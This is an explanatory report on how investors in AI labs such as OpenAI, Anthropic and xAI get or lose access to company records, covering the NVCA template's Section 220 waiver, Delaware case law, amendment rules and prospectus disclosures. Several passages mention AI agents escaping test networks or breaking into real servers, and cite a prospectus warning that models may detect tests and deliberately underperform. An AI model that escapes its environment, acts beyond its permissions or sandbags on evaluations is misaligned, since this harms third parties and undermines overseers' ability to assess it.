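An investor who signs NVCA's template unchanged gives up inspection rights under Section 220 for as long as the company stays private. Other investors can also vote to change the investor's contractual information rights. Those rights can end if the investor backs a competitor, and they normally end when the company lists on a stock exchange.

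### The waiver in Section 3.7

In Section 3.7 of the template investors' rights agreement, each investor "unconditionally and irrevocably" waives its right under Section 220 to inspect the company's stock ledger, list of stockholders and other books and records, including those of any subsidiary. The waiver also covers similar rights under other laws, binds anyone for whom the investor holds the shares, and lasts until the company lists. The waiver itself isn't one of the template's optional terms, so an agreement based on the template includes it unless an investor objects.

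Under the template, major investors keep their financial reports and their contractual right to inspect the company, while smaller investors get only the quarterly share count. A footnote explains that major investors already have information rights in the contract and that smaller ones need to understand how much of the company they own. This reasoning overlooks small investors who suspect that directors ignored a warning. They could have used Section 220 to ask for the board minutes about an agent that left its test network, but the template entitles them only to the share count.

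Major investors may also lose access to some confidential records. Section 220 has no general exception for confidential information, but the template's inspection clause does, so the contract could let a company withhold board minutes that might have been available under the statute.

The waiver applies to an investor only as a stockholder, so it shouldn't affect a director's separate right to inspect records. It probably doesn't affect the public benefit statement either, since the company must provide it even if no one asks. But an investor who found the statement vague could no longer use Section 220 to see the board papers behind it.

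According to the same footnote, a waiver that appears only in the charter or bylaws is ineffective, so a company needs each stockholder to agree to it in a contract. Someone who buys shares from an early investor without taking over that investor's contractual rights may never have agreed to Section 3.7, and could still make a demand under Section 220. To prevent this, a lab has to require every buyer to sign the waiver.

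### Whether a court would enforce the waiver

The template has each investor confirm that it reviewed the waiver with its lawyer and gave up its rights knowingly and voluntarily. The waiver applies only "to the fullest extent permitted by law". Drafters add language like this when they expect someone to challenge a clause.

The best-known Delaware case on these waivers, *Juul Labs v. Grove* (2020), left the main question open. Grove was a former employee of Juul, the e-cigarette company. DLA Piper's *Delaware Court of Chancery* (2020) explains that he received and later exercised stock options, and that the agreements he entered into along the way purported to limit his inspection rights. He then demanded records under California's inspection statute, and Juul sued him in Delaware.

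Vice Chancellor Laster first held that Grove hadn't waived his rights under California law. Morris James reports that a waiver of statutory rights requires "clear and affirmative" language. Juul's agreements referred only to Section 220, so the waiver didn't cover the California statute, according to Midpage, a legal research site.

Grove still lost because, under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations between the company and its stockholders, so he couldn't use a California statute to inspect a Delaware corporation. Laster didn't decide whether Grove had validly waived his rights under Section 220, because Grove hadn't yet made a demand under it. The blog post *Does This Ruling By V.C. Laster Decide The Constitutionality* quotes this part of the ruling.

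OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, so under the ruling, a stockholder who has waived Section 220 rights in either company can't rely on California law instead. The template's reference to "similar rights under other applicable law" is also broader than Juul's wording, although a court might not find it clear enough to cover a statute the template doesn't name.

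*Manti Holdings v. Authentix* (2021) is a closer guide on enforcement, although it concerned a different right. Delaware's Supreme Court enforced a contract in which sophisticated stockholders, advised by lawyers, had given up their statutory right to have a court value their shares after a merger. A venture fund that negotiated its investment in a lab is in much the same position, unlike an employee who had to accept standard terms to get stock options. A court would probably hold the fund to a waiver of its inspection rights, though the fund could argue that inspection deserves more protection than valuation because it helps stockholders uncover wrongdoing.

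### KT4 and Palantir

*KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019) shows that an investor can lose its contractual rights without its consent, and that Section 220 can then matter a great deal.

KT4 was a long-time investor in Palantir, then a private data software company. According to Potter Anderson's *KT4 Partners LLC v. Palantir Technologies Inc*, an investors' rights agreement let KT4 inspect Palantir's books and records and gave it a right of first offer on new shares. The relationship soured, and KT4 tried to sell its stake. KT4 also asked Palantir for information, and Palantir then amended the agreement on 1 September 2016. According to Midpage, the amendment cut back inspection and first-offer rights and raised the threshold for major investor status, so that KT4 effectively no longer qualified.

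KT4 then turned to Section 220. It said it wanted to value its stake and investigate possible wrongdoing. It had three suspicions:

- Palantir had repeatedly failed to hold annual stockholder meetings.
- Palantir had amended the agreement to cut KT4's rights after KT4 asked for information.
- Palantir may have breached stockholders' rights to notice of share sales and to take part in them.

Palantir rejected the demand and KT4 sued. According to Reed Smith (2019), the Court of Chancery accepted that investigating the amendments was a proper purpose but held that KT4 had not established valuation as one. This was unusual, because valuation is normally the easier purpose to justify.

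The court ordered Palantir to produce documents including its stock ledger, list of stockholders, audited annual accounts and records of stockholder meetings. It refused to make Palantir produce emails, although McCarter & English note that it had found the company neglected corporate formalities and did business informally by email. The court also restricted where KT4 could file a lawsuit based on the documents.

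KT4 appealed, and on 29 January 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that KT4 should get emails about the amendments. Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Addresses Emails and Jurisdictional Use Conditions* attributes the ruling mainly to Palantir's lack of the usual formal records, such as minutes and resolutions. According to JD Supra, the test was whether records were "essential and sufficient" to the stockholder's purpose. Without the emails, KT4 couldn't properly investigate who had decided to change the agreement, or why.

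Morris James quotes the court as saying that a company that does its formal business by email "cannot use its own choice of medium to keep shareholders in the dark". A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Grants Stockholder's Section 220 Demand As To Certain Email* (2019) reports that the court also allowed the exceptions KT4 wanted to the limit on where it could sue.

KT4 won access to documents, but the ruling didn't restore its contractual rights or decide whether Palantir had been entitled to cut them. Even getting the documents would be harder for a similar investor today because Delaware narrowed Section 220 in March 2025, though investors can still get emails in place of missing minutes. An investor who had signed the current template would also have waived its Section 220 rights, so an amendment like Palantir's could leave it with only a share count.

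### How a majority can change the rights

Under the template, the company can amend major investors' rights to reports and inspection with written consent from the holders of a majority of major investors' shares. The parties can set a different percentage. The amendment binds all investors. The company must promptly notify those who didn't consent, but the amendment stands even if the company fails to do so.

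Suppose a lab sets its major investor threshold at one million shares, and five investors meet it:

| Investor | Shares | After the threshold rises to five million |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 40 million | Still a major investor |
| Fund B | 25 million | Still a major investor |
| Fund C | 20 million | Still a major investor |
| Fund D | 12 million | Still a major investor |
| Fund E | 3 million | Loses reports and inspection |

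On Monday, Fund E asks for the log of an incident in which an agent reached a customer's server. On Friday, the lab raises the threshold for major investors to five million shares with the consent of Funds A and B, which together hold 65% of the major investors' shares. Fund E holds only three million shares, worth $1.5 billion at $500 each, so it no longer has a contractual right to the log or the lab's annual accounts.

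The template also requires an investor's own consent to any change affecting it, unless the change "applies to all Investors in the same fashion". Fund E could argue that its consent was needed because the lab aimed the change at one investor. The lab would reply that every investor faces the same threshold, and that a more specific clause lets the majority alone approve changes to major investors' rights. The lab probably has the better reading of the contract, though the timing would look bad in court, as it did for Palantir.

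Funds A and B lose nothing by agreeing. They may prefer that fewer people see the lab's confidential information, and they have little reason to annoy the lab's management over a smaller fund's request. The template also allows retroactive waivers, so if the lab had ignored Fund E's request for a month, the majority might be able to excuse that afterwards.

Fund E could have protected itself when it invested by having the agreement name it or by getting a side letter, which other investors normally can't amend. It could also have asked for a separate vote. NVCA suggests that each group of investors should generally be able to waive its own rights, which would stop a few large funds from deciding for everyone.

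### Losing access by backing a rival

Investors can also lose information rights because of what else they own. Optional wording in the template lets a company deny financial reports, inspections and an observer seat to an investor that is a competitor. OpenAI has described a condition that could affect more investors.

In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk and xAI claimed that the company had told investors not to fund its competitors, and asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to forbid this. *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'* (Foretek, 6 February 2025) reported that Altman had denied the claim in a written declaration. The court's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes the declaration.

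OpenAI told some investors in its October 2024 round, who were going to have continuing access to its confidential information, that it would have to end that access if they made "non-passive investments" in its competitors. Altman called this necessary to prevent misuse of the information, and said he understood it to be industry standard. He also said that, to his knowledge, nobody had made investing in the round conditional on staying out of rival labs.

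The court refused the injunction on 4 March 2025 but took no position on what OpenAI had told investors. xAI had relied mainly on three newspaper articles, to which the court gave little weight, and admitted that it couldn't provide a declaration from any investor to confirm its theory. Altman had a reason to make the condition sound mild but little reason to invent it, so his declaration is good evidence that some of OpenAI's investors had a right to confidential information that others lacked. It doesn't show whether the information included safety records.

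The passages the court quotes don't define a non-passive investment. A fund that bought 1% of Anthropic and had no role in running it would presumably be passive. A fund with a director on Anthropic's board presumably would not be, and it would also lose the template's exemption for financial investors. A fund with only a board observer is harder to classify. It could keep the exemption, which depends on the right to choose directors. But NVCA describes observer rights as inconsistent with a passive investment in its notes on national security reviews, a different subject, and OpenAI might take the same view.

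OpenAI has a sensible reason for the condition, since a fund that helps run two competing labs could carry one lab's plans to the other, even by accident. But it would also be unusually well placed to judge safety. If it knew that one lab's agents had left their test network twice in a year and the other's 20 times, it could ask the second lab what it was doing differently. Under OpenAI's condition, an investor who takes an active role at a rival loses the chance to compare them this way.

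### What ends when a company lists

Under the template, a company preparing to list can stop sending financial reports before investors' rights formally end if it reasonably concludes that SEC rules require this. The pause can begin 30 to 60 days before the company expects to file its registration statement (the document that contains the prospectus), and the parties choose the exact number of days. The company must resume the reports if it stops actively pursuing the listing.

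It isn't obvious whether a confidential filing counts or only a public one. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and published its prospectus on 26 October. If its agreements followed the template and the confidential draft counted, the company could have stopped sending reports at some point between 2 April and 2 May. Investors might then have missed the first-quarter accounts, which would have been due on 15 May. Some buyers in the Series H round, announced on 28 May, might never have received a quarterly report under the contract. If only the public filing counted, the suspension couldn't have started before 27 August, and investors would have received accounts for the first two quarters.

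The same question matters for longer at OpenAI, which submitted its draft in June 2026 and may not list until 2027. A suspension covering that whole period could last a year, though investors could argue that a company without a set date isn't actively pursuing a listing.

Section 3.4 ends the rights to reports, inspection and an observer immediately before the company completes its initial public offering. They also end if the company has to start filing regular public reports for another reason, such as having too many stockholders. An investor who signed the template would see these changes:

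| Right or duty | While the company is private | After it lists |
|---|---|---|
| Financial reports | Major investors receive them | Replaced by public reports |
| Contractual inspection | Major investors may request it | None |
| Board observer | A named investor may send one | None |
| Section 220 | Waived | Available again |
| Duty to keep the company's information secret | Applies | Still applies to information that isn't public |

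The SEC's Regulation FD generally bars listed companies from giving important non-public information to selected investors, but makes an exception for people who expressly agree to keep it confidential. NVCA's notes are therefore slightly too strict in stating that a company with registered shares will have to limit what it tells investors to what it files with the SEC. An investor could negotiate a right to safety reports that continues after a listing, but it would have to avoid trading while it knew something important that the public didn't, which many funds would find too restrictive.

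A safety clause can also end by accident. The template's promises on subjects such as cybersecurity and bribery mostly end at the listing too. If an investor's lawyers add a safety-reporting duty to that part of the agreement, it will also end at the listing unless they write an exception.

Under the template, major investors in Anthropic would have lost their contractual information rights when the company listed in November 2026. Investors subject to the 180-day limit on selling would have had to hold their shares into May 2027 without the private information they used to receive. But the listing would also have ended investors' waivers of their Section 220 rights. A small investor who could previously ask only for a share count could then use Section 220, on its usual conditions, to seek board minutes about the hacking tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies.

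xAI's investors may have lost some of their rights before SpaceX listed. The template has an optional clause that ends inspection and observer rights when another company buys the business. Financial reports end at that point only if investors receive cash or publicly traded shares, or if the buyer gives them comparable financial information. SpaceX was still private when it absorbed xAI's parent in February 2026. If it paid in its own shares, investors with this clause could have argued that they were still entitled to financial reports for the four months before the June listing. They would not have regained Section 220 afterwards, because SpaceX is a Texas corporation.

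Only the signed agreements can confirm which of these terms apply to Anthropic, xAI or SpaceX. The parties may have changed the number of days, removed the waiver or given a large investor rights that survive a listing. A cloud company might also have information rights in a supply contract, which wouldn't normally end because its customer went public.

### What Anthropic's prospectus tells investors

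After a listing, investors depend mostly on what the company publishes. Anthropic's prospectus is an unusually useful example because so much of it concerns safety. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 93 of the public version's 335 pages describe risks.

*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) described an earlier draft of the filing that Reuters had reviewed. The draft's main body was 261 pages long, with about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business. SpaceX's prospectus had about 38 pages on risks out of 277.

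Page counts are a poor measure of candour, however, because companies have a legal reason to warn investors about everything that might go wrong, and long lists of risks are common in these filings. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic still plays down the danger and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary technical problem. Wang and Soni point out that few companies, if any, have warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction. Both can be right, since a company can mention an extreme risk without explaining how likely it is.

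In the draft, Anthropic warned that its models may detect when it is testing them, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with real users. A model that completes 12 of 40 hacking exercises, for example, might have been able to complete 20 but held back. Even an investor with every transcript would face this problem, so access to test results is less useful than it seems. Anthropic also said that some abilities might be discovered only after a release, when they had already caused a serious incident.

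In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly. It also said it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. An investor learns from this that release decisions can be close, but would need the test report and the recommendations to management to find out how close a particular decision was.

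Anthropic describes a September 2025 incident in which, it says, Chinese state-sponsored hackers manipulated its coding tool to attack roughly 30 targets and succeeded in a small number of cases. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic also cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when models act on their own. But Anthropic chose these examples and had already made the 2025 attack public. A full log would let investors count incidents and see whether they were becoming more common.

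The draft gave no figure for spending on safety research. Anthropic called the work "resource-intensive" and said that safety has to compete with computing power and staff for limited funds. It had said separately that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research during a sample week in July. That figure helps investors only a little, because one week doesn't show whether the share is rising, and they can't convert it to dollars without knowing the total cost of research computing. Companies often revise drafts before publishing them, so the missing figure and the warning about model awareness are firm evidence only of what Anthropic had written by September.

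Press coverage of the prospectus mentions no disagreement among staff about a release. Readers could learn more from staff themselves. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

People who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a materially false or misleading statement in the prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them. An officer's answer in a private meeting doesn't carry the same protection. Investors who bought years earlier and kept their shares generally can't bring this kind of claim over the prospectus.

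Anthropic must now also publish quarterly and annual reports. SEC rules require a listed company to disclose a cyberattack on its own systems within four business days of deciding that the attack is material, but they don't clearly require the same disclosure when the company's model breaks into someone else's systems.

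## What is known of the terms at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Outsiders can only partly check how closely the three labs' contracts follow NVCA's template. OpenAI has kept most of its investor agreements confidential. Anthropic had to file documents with the SEC to list, and SpaceX has published the contract by which it absorbed xAI's parent. The public documents show fairly well who owns and controls each lab, but contain much less about what an investor may inspect.

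### OpenAI as a limited liability company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a limited partnership that could take investors' money, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The business later moved into a limited liability company called OpenAI Global, which the nonprofit controlled. Microsoft owned part of OpenAI Global directly, while staff and most other investors owned interests in a holding company above it. Most investors therefore had no direct stake in the company that built and tested the models.

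The owners of an LLC are called members, and their rights depend mainly on a contract called the operating agreement. OpenAI published an extract from its own, in which it warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and stated that its mission came before profit. The extract deals with financial risk and doesn't show what members could inspect.

Delaware's LLC law has its own inspection rule, Section 18-305. A member with a purpose related to its investment may ask for the company's tax returns, information on its business and finances, and other information about its affairs that is "just and reasonable". The last category is broad enough that a member could have tried to use it to see an incident log.

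But the statute also allows the operating agreement to restrict members' rights to information, and allows the managers to withhold anything they believe in good faith would harm the company if disclosed. NVCA's inspection clause, by contrast, requires a company's belief that information is confidential to be reasonable as well as honest. If OpenAI's managers had honestly believed that showing a member the incident log would damage the business, the member would have had little prospect of seeing it, even if the operating agreement did not restrict access.

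Some investors may not have been members. OpenAI reportedly sold its October 2024 round as convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, with conversion dependent on the company restructuring. A lender has no inspection right as an owner until its loan converts, so any information rights it has before then come from its contract. Altman's declaration in the xAI lawsuit indicates that some buyers in that round had continuing access to confidential information, but the full terms aren't public.

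### OpenAI as a public benefit corporation

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI replaced this structure with OpenAI Group, a Delaware public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Staff and other investors held the remaining 47%.

Investors who had held LLC interests now owned stock, so Section 220 applied to them unless they waived it. The effect on their access to safety records was mixed:

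| Safety record | Under the LLC statute | Under Section 220 |
|---|---|---|
| Board minutes about a failed test | Available if "just and reasonable", unless the agreement or managers blocked it | On the closed list |
| Incident log that never reached the board | The same | Only with a compelling need |
| Researcher's email objecting to a release | The same | Only with a compelling need |

OpenAI's restructuring gave its investors a firmer right to formal records, because a company can't refuse a proper Section 220 demand just by calling board minutes confidential. However, investors can no longer argue that it is "just and reasonable" to share an engineer's log. Delaware had limited Section 220 to a fixed list of records seven months before the restructuring, so OpenAI's investors never had the older version, which stockholders had used to get emails from Palantir.

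All this assumes that the investors kept their statutory rights. It isn't public whether OpenAI Group adopted NVCA's waiver. If it did, a small investor has neither the LLC right nor the Section 220 right, and may be entitled only to a share count.

Microsoft could also learn about OpenAI's models by testing them itself. Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, it holds rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It also has rights to confidential research methods, including models that OpenAI intends only for internal use, until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. Microsoft could therefore run 40 hacking exercises and find that a model completes 12 of them, without asking OpenAI for its results. It would still need OpenAI's cooperation to read the incident log or find out who had objected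 to a release.

OpenAI's draft registration statement could eventually reveal some of the unknown terms. Companies usually file their investors' rights agreement with their registration statement, as BETA Technologies did. But OpenAI submitted its draft confidentially and doesn't have to publish it until 15 days before the company starts marketing the shares to investors. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, the terms may stay private until then.

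### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of stock. The letters don't follow the order of the alphabet:

| Class | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, staff, most investors and the public | One vote per share, with 49.9% of the vote on general matters between them |
| N | Holders including Amazon and Google | Shares in profits like Class A, but without its votes |
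| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | A single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects a majority of the board |
| E | Staff | Votes on special matters only, with no claim on profits |

The table draws on Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Who owns the company and who really calls the shots?* and an account by thezvi. Class E is the most unusual of the five classes. According to thezvi, staff receive its votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and together with the founders they can overrule the trust.

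A fund with 10% of the Class A shares would have only about 5% of the vote on general matters. The founders also have Class A shares. Financial Express reports that each of the seven has 1.6% of the total vote through individual holdings, or about 11% between them. If they voted those shares the same way as Founder LLC, the combined vote would be about 61%.

The public offering was for Class A shares, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO*. Class N shares are meant for particular holders and convert to Class A when sold. If Amazon sold its stake, the buyers would get votes that Amazon never had. The Straits Times describes Anthropic's strategic partners as having "minimal voting rights" rather than none. Delaware law, for example, generally gives even a non-voting class a vote on a charter amendment that would damage its shares' special rights.

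### What Amazon and Google lose without votes

The statutory right to inspect under Section 220 extends to holders of non-voting shares, so Amazon could in principle demand the minutes of a board meeting about the July 2026 break-ins. It would need a proper purpose, and Anthropic could argue that Amazon, as a competitor, wanted the minutes for its own product plans.

An investor without votes loses more where information comes from being asked for a vote. Before the listing, it couldn't withhold consent to a new round until Anthropic answered its questions, however much it had invested. It also couldn't help elect a director who might later share what the board learned.

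After a listing, the largest difference may be in shareholder proposals. The SEC has traditionally let even small stockholders put certain proposals on a company's ballot, including requests for a report on a particular risk. A stockholder could propose, for example, that Anthropic publish a yearly count of incidents in which its models left their test environments. But the rule covers only holders whose shares can vote on the proposal, so a Class N holder would have to persuade a Class A holder to submit it, and the founders could still vote it down.

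Amazon's SEC filings describe its early investments in Anthropic as convertible notes, and in 2025 it reported that some of these had become non-voting preferred stock. Amazon was thus at first a lender, with no rights under Section 220, and later also a stockholder without votes. Convertible notes remained important to Anthropic's funding in 2026. A *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi attributes $72 billion of Anthropic's loss in the first half of that year to changes in the value of these notes and other instruments. Most of the loss therefore came from the rise in Anthropic's value rather than from spending.

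Google's formal access was also limited. The *New York Times* reported in March 2025, from court filings, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. More than a year later, outsiders still lacked full information about Amazon's and Google's holdings. Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's listing would reveal how much the two companies had at stake.

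A technology company investing in an AI lab may prefer non-voting shares because US merger rules generally require companies to notify the government before buying a large block of voting shares, but not non-voting ones. The investor can still negotiate a contractual right to information, so its share class is weak evidence of what it knows.

Anthropic's investors' rights agreement, if it had one, would settle the matter. Such an agreement would normally be among the exhibits to the registration statement on the SEC's website. The share classes don't show whether its inspection clause would match NVCA's, omit the exception for confidential information as BETA's did, or give Amazon and Google their own terms.

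### xAI from its founding to the SpaceX merger

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had dropped this status by May 2024. Nevada requires benefit corporations to report to stockholders each year on the benefit they have promoted. Investors therefore lost a possible source of information about safety, although the company would have written the report itself.

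On 28 March 2025, xAI acquired X Holdings, the owner of the social network X, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The combined business had a new parent, X.AI Holdings, and investors in either company now owned part of both the AI lab and the social network.

SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), the contract for its takeover of X.AI Holdings, is the best public evidence of xAI investors' position. It shows that X.AI Holdings had issued about 3.2 billion shares by 30 January 2026, about 64% of them preferred stock. Three of the agreement's terms suggest that investors had little power to demand information.

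X.AI Holdings had a single director, as xAI had at its founding. No investor had its own director who could ask for test reports.

xAI stated that it wasn't a party to any voting agreement, the contract that usually lets some investors choose directors. A confidential list of exceptions could qualify that statement, but it is consistent with xAI having one director.

Third, the preferred stockholders had a separate vote on the merger, but most of them may have had little influence over it. The merger needed a majority of the preferred stock's voting power. Series A made up about 37% of the preferred shares, and the agreement classes it as "high vote" stock without giving the number of votes per share. Even at two votes each, Series A holders would have had about 54% of the preferred vote, enough to approve the merger without any votes from Series B to Series E. The agreement doesn't identify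 the Series A holders, but some were probably insiders, because it let staff who owned these shares take cash.

Investors also had little time to ask questions. The companies signed the agreement on Saturday 31 January and scheduled the closing for Monday 2 February. A fund that first heard of the deal that weekend could hardly have reviewed a year of model test results before deciding whether to support it.

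### What SpaceX asked xAI to disclose

The merger agreement contains much weaker assurances about xAI than a venture investor would expect. NVCA's template has a company give assurances about its lawsuits, legal compliance, major contracts and intellectual property. In the merger agreement, xAI gave them only about its legal existence, its shares and its authority to make the deal, and not about how its models behaved or whether anyone had threatened to sue over them.

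SpaceX could back out of the merger if xAI's business suffered serious harm between signing and closing, but that protection lasted only two days. The statements in the merger agreement expired when the merger took effect.

The likely explanation is that Musk controlled both companies, so SpaceX didn't need a contract to find out about a failed test at xAI. He signed for xAI as its president, while SpaceX's finance chief signed for SpaceX. SpaceX's other stockholders might have benefited from fuller disclosure, since they were about to share the cost of any lawsuit over xAI's models.

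The agreement required xAI to give SpaceX a complete list of its contracts with stockholders about their shares, which should include any investors' rights agreement or side letter. The list is part of a confidential disclosure letter, and SpaceX notes that it left some schedules and attachments out of the public copy of the agreement, as SEC rules allow. The SEC can ask for the omitted documents, but an investor reading the filing can't tell how many of these contracts there were.

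### What xAI's investors received

Outside investors received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. Only staff and others who worked for xAI could choose cash instead, at $75.46 a share. At that price, all of xAI's issued shares were worth about $241 billion.

A fund that owned one million Series E shares would have received 143,300 shares of SpaceX Class A stock, which became 716,500 after a five-for-one split on 4 May. At SpaceX's expected public offering price of $135, they would have been worth about $97 million, compared with $75 million at the merger price. The fund would have made money but owned a much smaller share of a larger company.

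That matters for inspection, because under Texas law a shareholder can qualify by owning at least 5% of the shares or by holding shares for six months. An investor with a quarter of xAI would have owned about 4.4% of SpaceX after the public offering, so it would have had to meet the six-month requirement. If it received its SpaceX shares on 2 February, it could have qualified from 2 August.

Some investors had agreed on 19 December 2025 to buy Series E shares but hadn't completed the purchase when the merger took effect. The agreement turned their right to buy xAI shares into a right to buy SpaceX shares, provided they paid in full. These commitments covered about 35 million xAI shares, worth roughly $2.6 billion at the merger price. Tesla received 19 million SpaceX shares in connection with the merger after a regulatory review ended in March. Any questions Series E buyers asked in December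 would have been about xAI's models, and the answers wouldn't have covered rockets or satellites.

The merger may also have ended whatever information rights xAI's investors had. Under the agreement, investors accepted SpaceX shares "in full satisfaction of all rights pertaining to the shares" they gave up. SpaceX could argue that this included rights to reports and inspection. An investor could reply that those rights came from a separate contract with xAI and weren't part of the shares. SpaceX paid outside investors in stock, so any whose contract included NVCA's optional acquisition clause could still have claimed financial reports until the June listing. Outsiders can't tell whether SpaceX or the investors would win without seeing the original contract.

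The lab changed legal form again on the day of the merger. A SpaceX subsidiary first merged into X.AI Holdings, which then merged into a second SpaceX subsidiary, a Nevada LLC that took the name X.AI Holdings LLC. SpaceX is the LLC's only owner, so SpaceX shareholders aren't members of it and have no direct claim to its records.

SpaceX investors get more financial detail than most private investors. The company reports separate results for its AI segment, which had $818 million in revenue and an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The segment spent $2.4 billion on research and development, up from $908 million a year earlier. SpaceX doesn't report spending on safety testing separately, so a reader can't tell whether it grew as fast as the rest.

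Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, represents an investor with a link to xAI. The filing connects him to about 503 million shares held by funds of his firm, Valor Equity Partners, one of which is named VSV II XAI Holdings. He is well placed to ask about xAI's tests. Whether he could share the answers with his funds would depend on Texas law and on any promises he has made to SpaceX.

The registration statement also includes Exhibits 4.1 and 4.2, in the group that SEC rules reserve for documents defining security holders' rights. Such exhibits are often an investors' rights agreement or a sample share certificate, so the exhibit numbers alone don't show whether SpaceX's earlier investors had an inspection clause.

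### Government findings on large cloud investors

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has seen contracts that are not public. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their investments and partnerships. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covers the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic.

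The staff found four main kinds of term in these partnerships:

- The cloud companies received large equity stakes and some rights to share in revenue.
- They received certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity.
- The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services.
- The partners shared important resources and information.

The staff warned that the partnerships could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others couldn't get. This is the strongest official evidence that some investors in AI labs learn much more than they would under NVCA's template. But the staff were concerned about competition, and their main findings don't include a right to safety test results, incident logs or records of disagreement. Technical information shared to build a product might still include test results, since a cloud company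 selling a model to its customers has a reason to ask what the model does wrong.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at the same three partnerships to decide whether its merger rules applied. One test was whether the investor could materially influence the lab's commercial policy.

| Investor and lab | Date | What the CMA decided |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | The deal didn't meet the thresholds for a merger review |
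| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google hadn't gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence from 2019 but hadn't gained control |

The CMA's three decisions are a poor guide to what the investors knew, because the CMA asked who could influence a lab. An investor can read every test report without having any influence over the lab's plans. Investors with influence may also be left uninformed. By the CMA's account, Microsoft already had material influence over OpenAI in November 2023, yet it learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. The Amazon decision is the least informative, because the CMA decided it on the jurisdictional thresholds and didn't need to determine how much influence Amazon had. None of the three decisions was based on safety.

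A cloud company may learn more about a lab from its contract to supply computing than from its shares. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by thezvi, reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, "regardless of actual usage". A supplier negotiating a contract of that size can reasonably ask whether the lab's agents might damage its data centres, whatever class of stock it owns.

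Supply contracts can also protect the lab's information. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to provide computing capacity to Anthropic, its competitor in AI, for a monthly fee until May 2029. According to SpaceX's summary of the contract, Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and related data. The summary doesn't mention any right for SpaceX to see test results. Either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could threaten to do so to get information about an incident, but it would lose a large customer if it followed through.

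### The documents by lab

The table lists the main documents and how much of each is public. "Unconfirmed" means that the prospectus coverage and exhibit numbers don't establish the document's terms. The document itself may still be public.

| Lab | Document | Public? | Relevant clause | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | LLC operating agreement | Extract only | Mission comes before profit; information terms unknown | In force until October 2025 |
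| OpenAI | Conditions for some investors in the 2024 round | Partly, through a court ruling | Access to confidential information ends after a non-passive investment in a rival | October 2024 |
| OpenAI | Partnership agreement with Microsoft | Summary only | Rights to models, including some for internal use | October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Investors' rights agreement of OpenAI Group | No | Unknown | Unknown |
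| Anthropic | Prospectus | Yes | Amazon and Google hold Class N shares without ordinary votes | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Investors' rights agreement | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | Investment agreements with Amazon and Google | Not in full; FTC staff describe such terms generally | Some rights to consultation and information; no safety right among the main findings | FTC report, January 2025 |
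| xAI | Series E purchase agreement | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 19 December 2025 |
| xAI | Merger agreement with SpaceX | Yes, without some attachments | SpaceX shares satisfy "all rights pertaining to the shares" | 31 January 2026 |
| xAI | List of contracts with stockholders | Not in the public merger agreement | Unknown | January 2026 |
| SpaceX | Exhibits 4.1 and 4.2 | Filed with the SEC | Unconfirmed | By 3 June 2026 |
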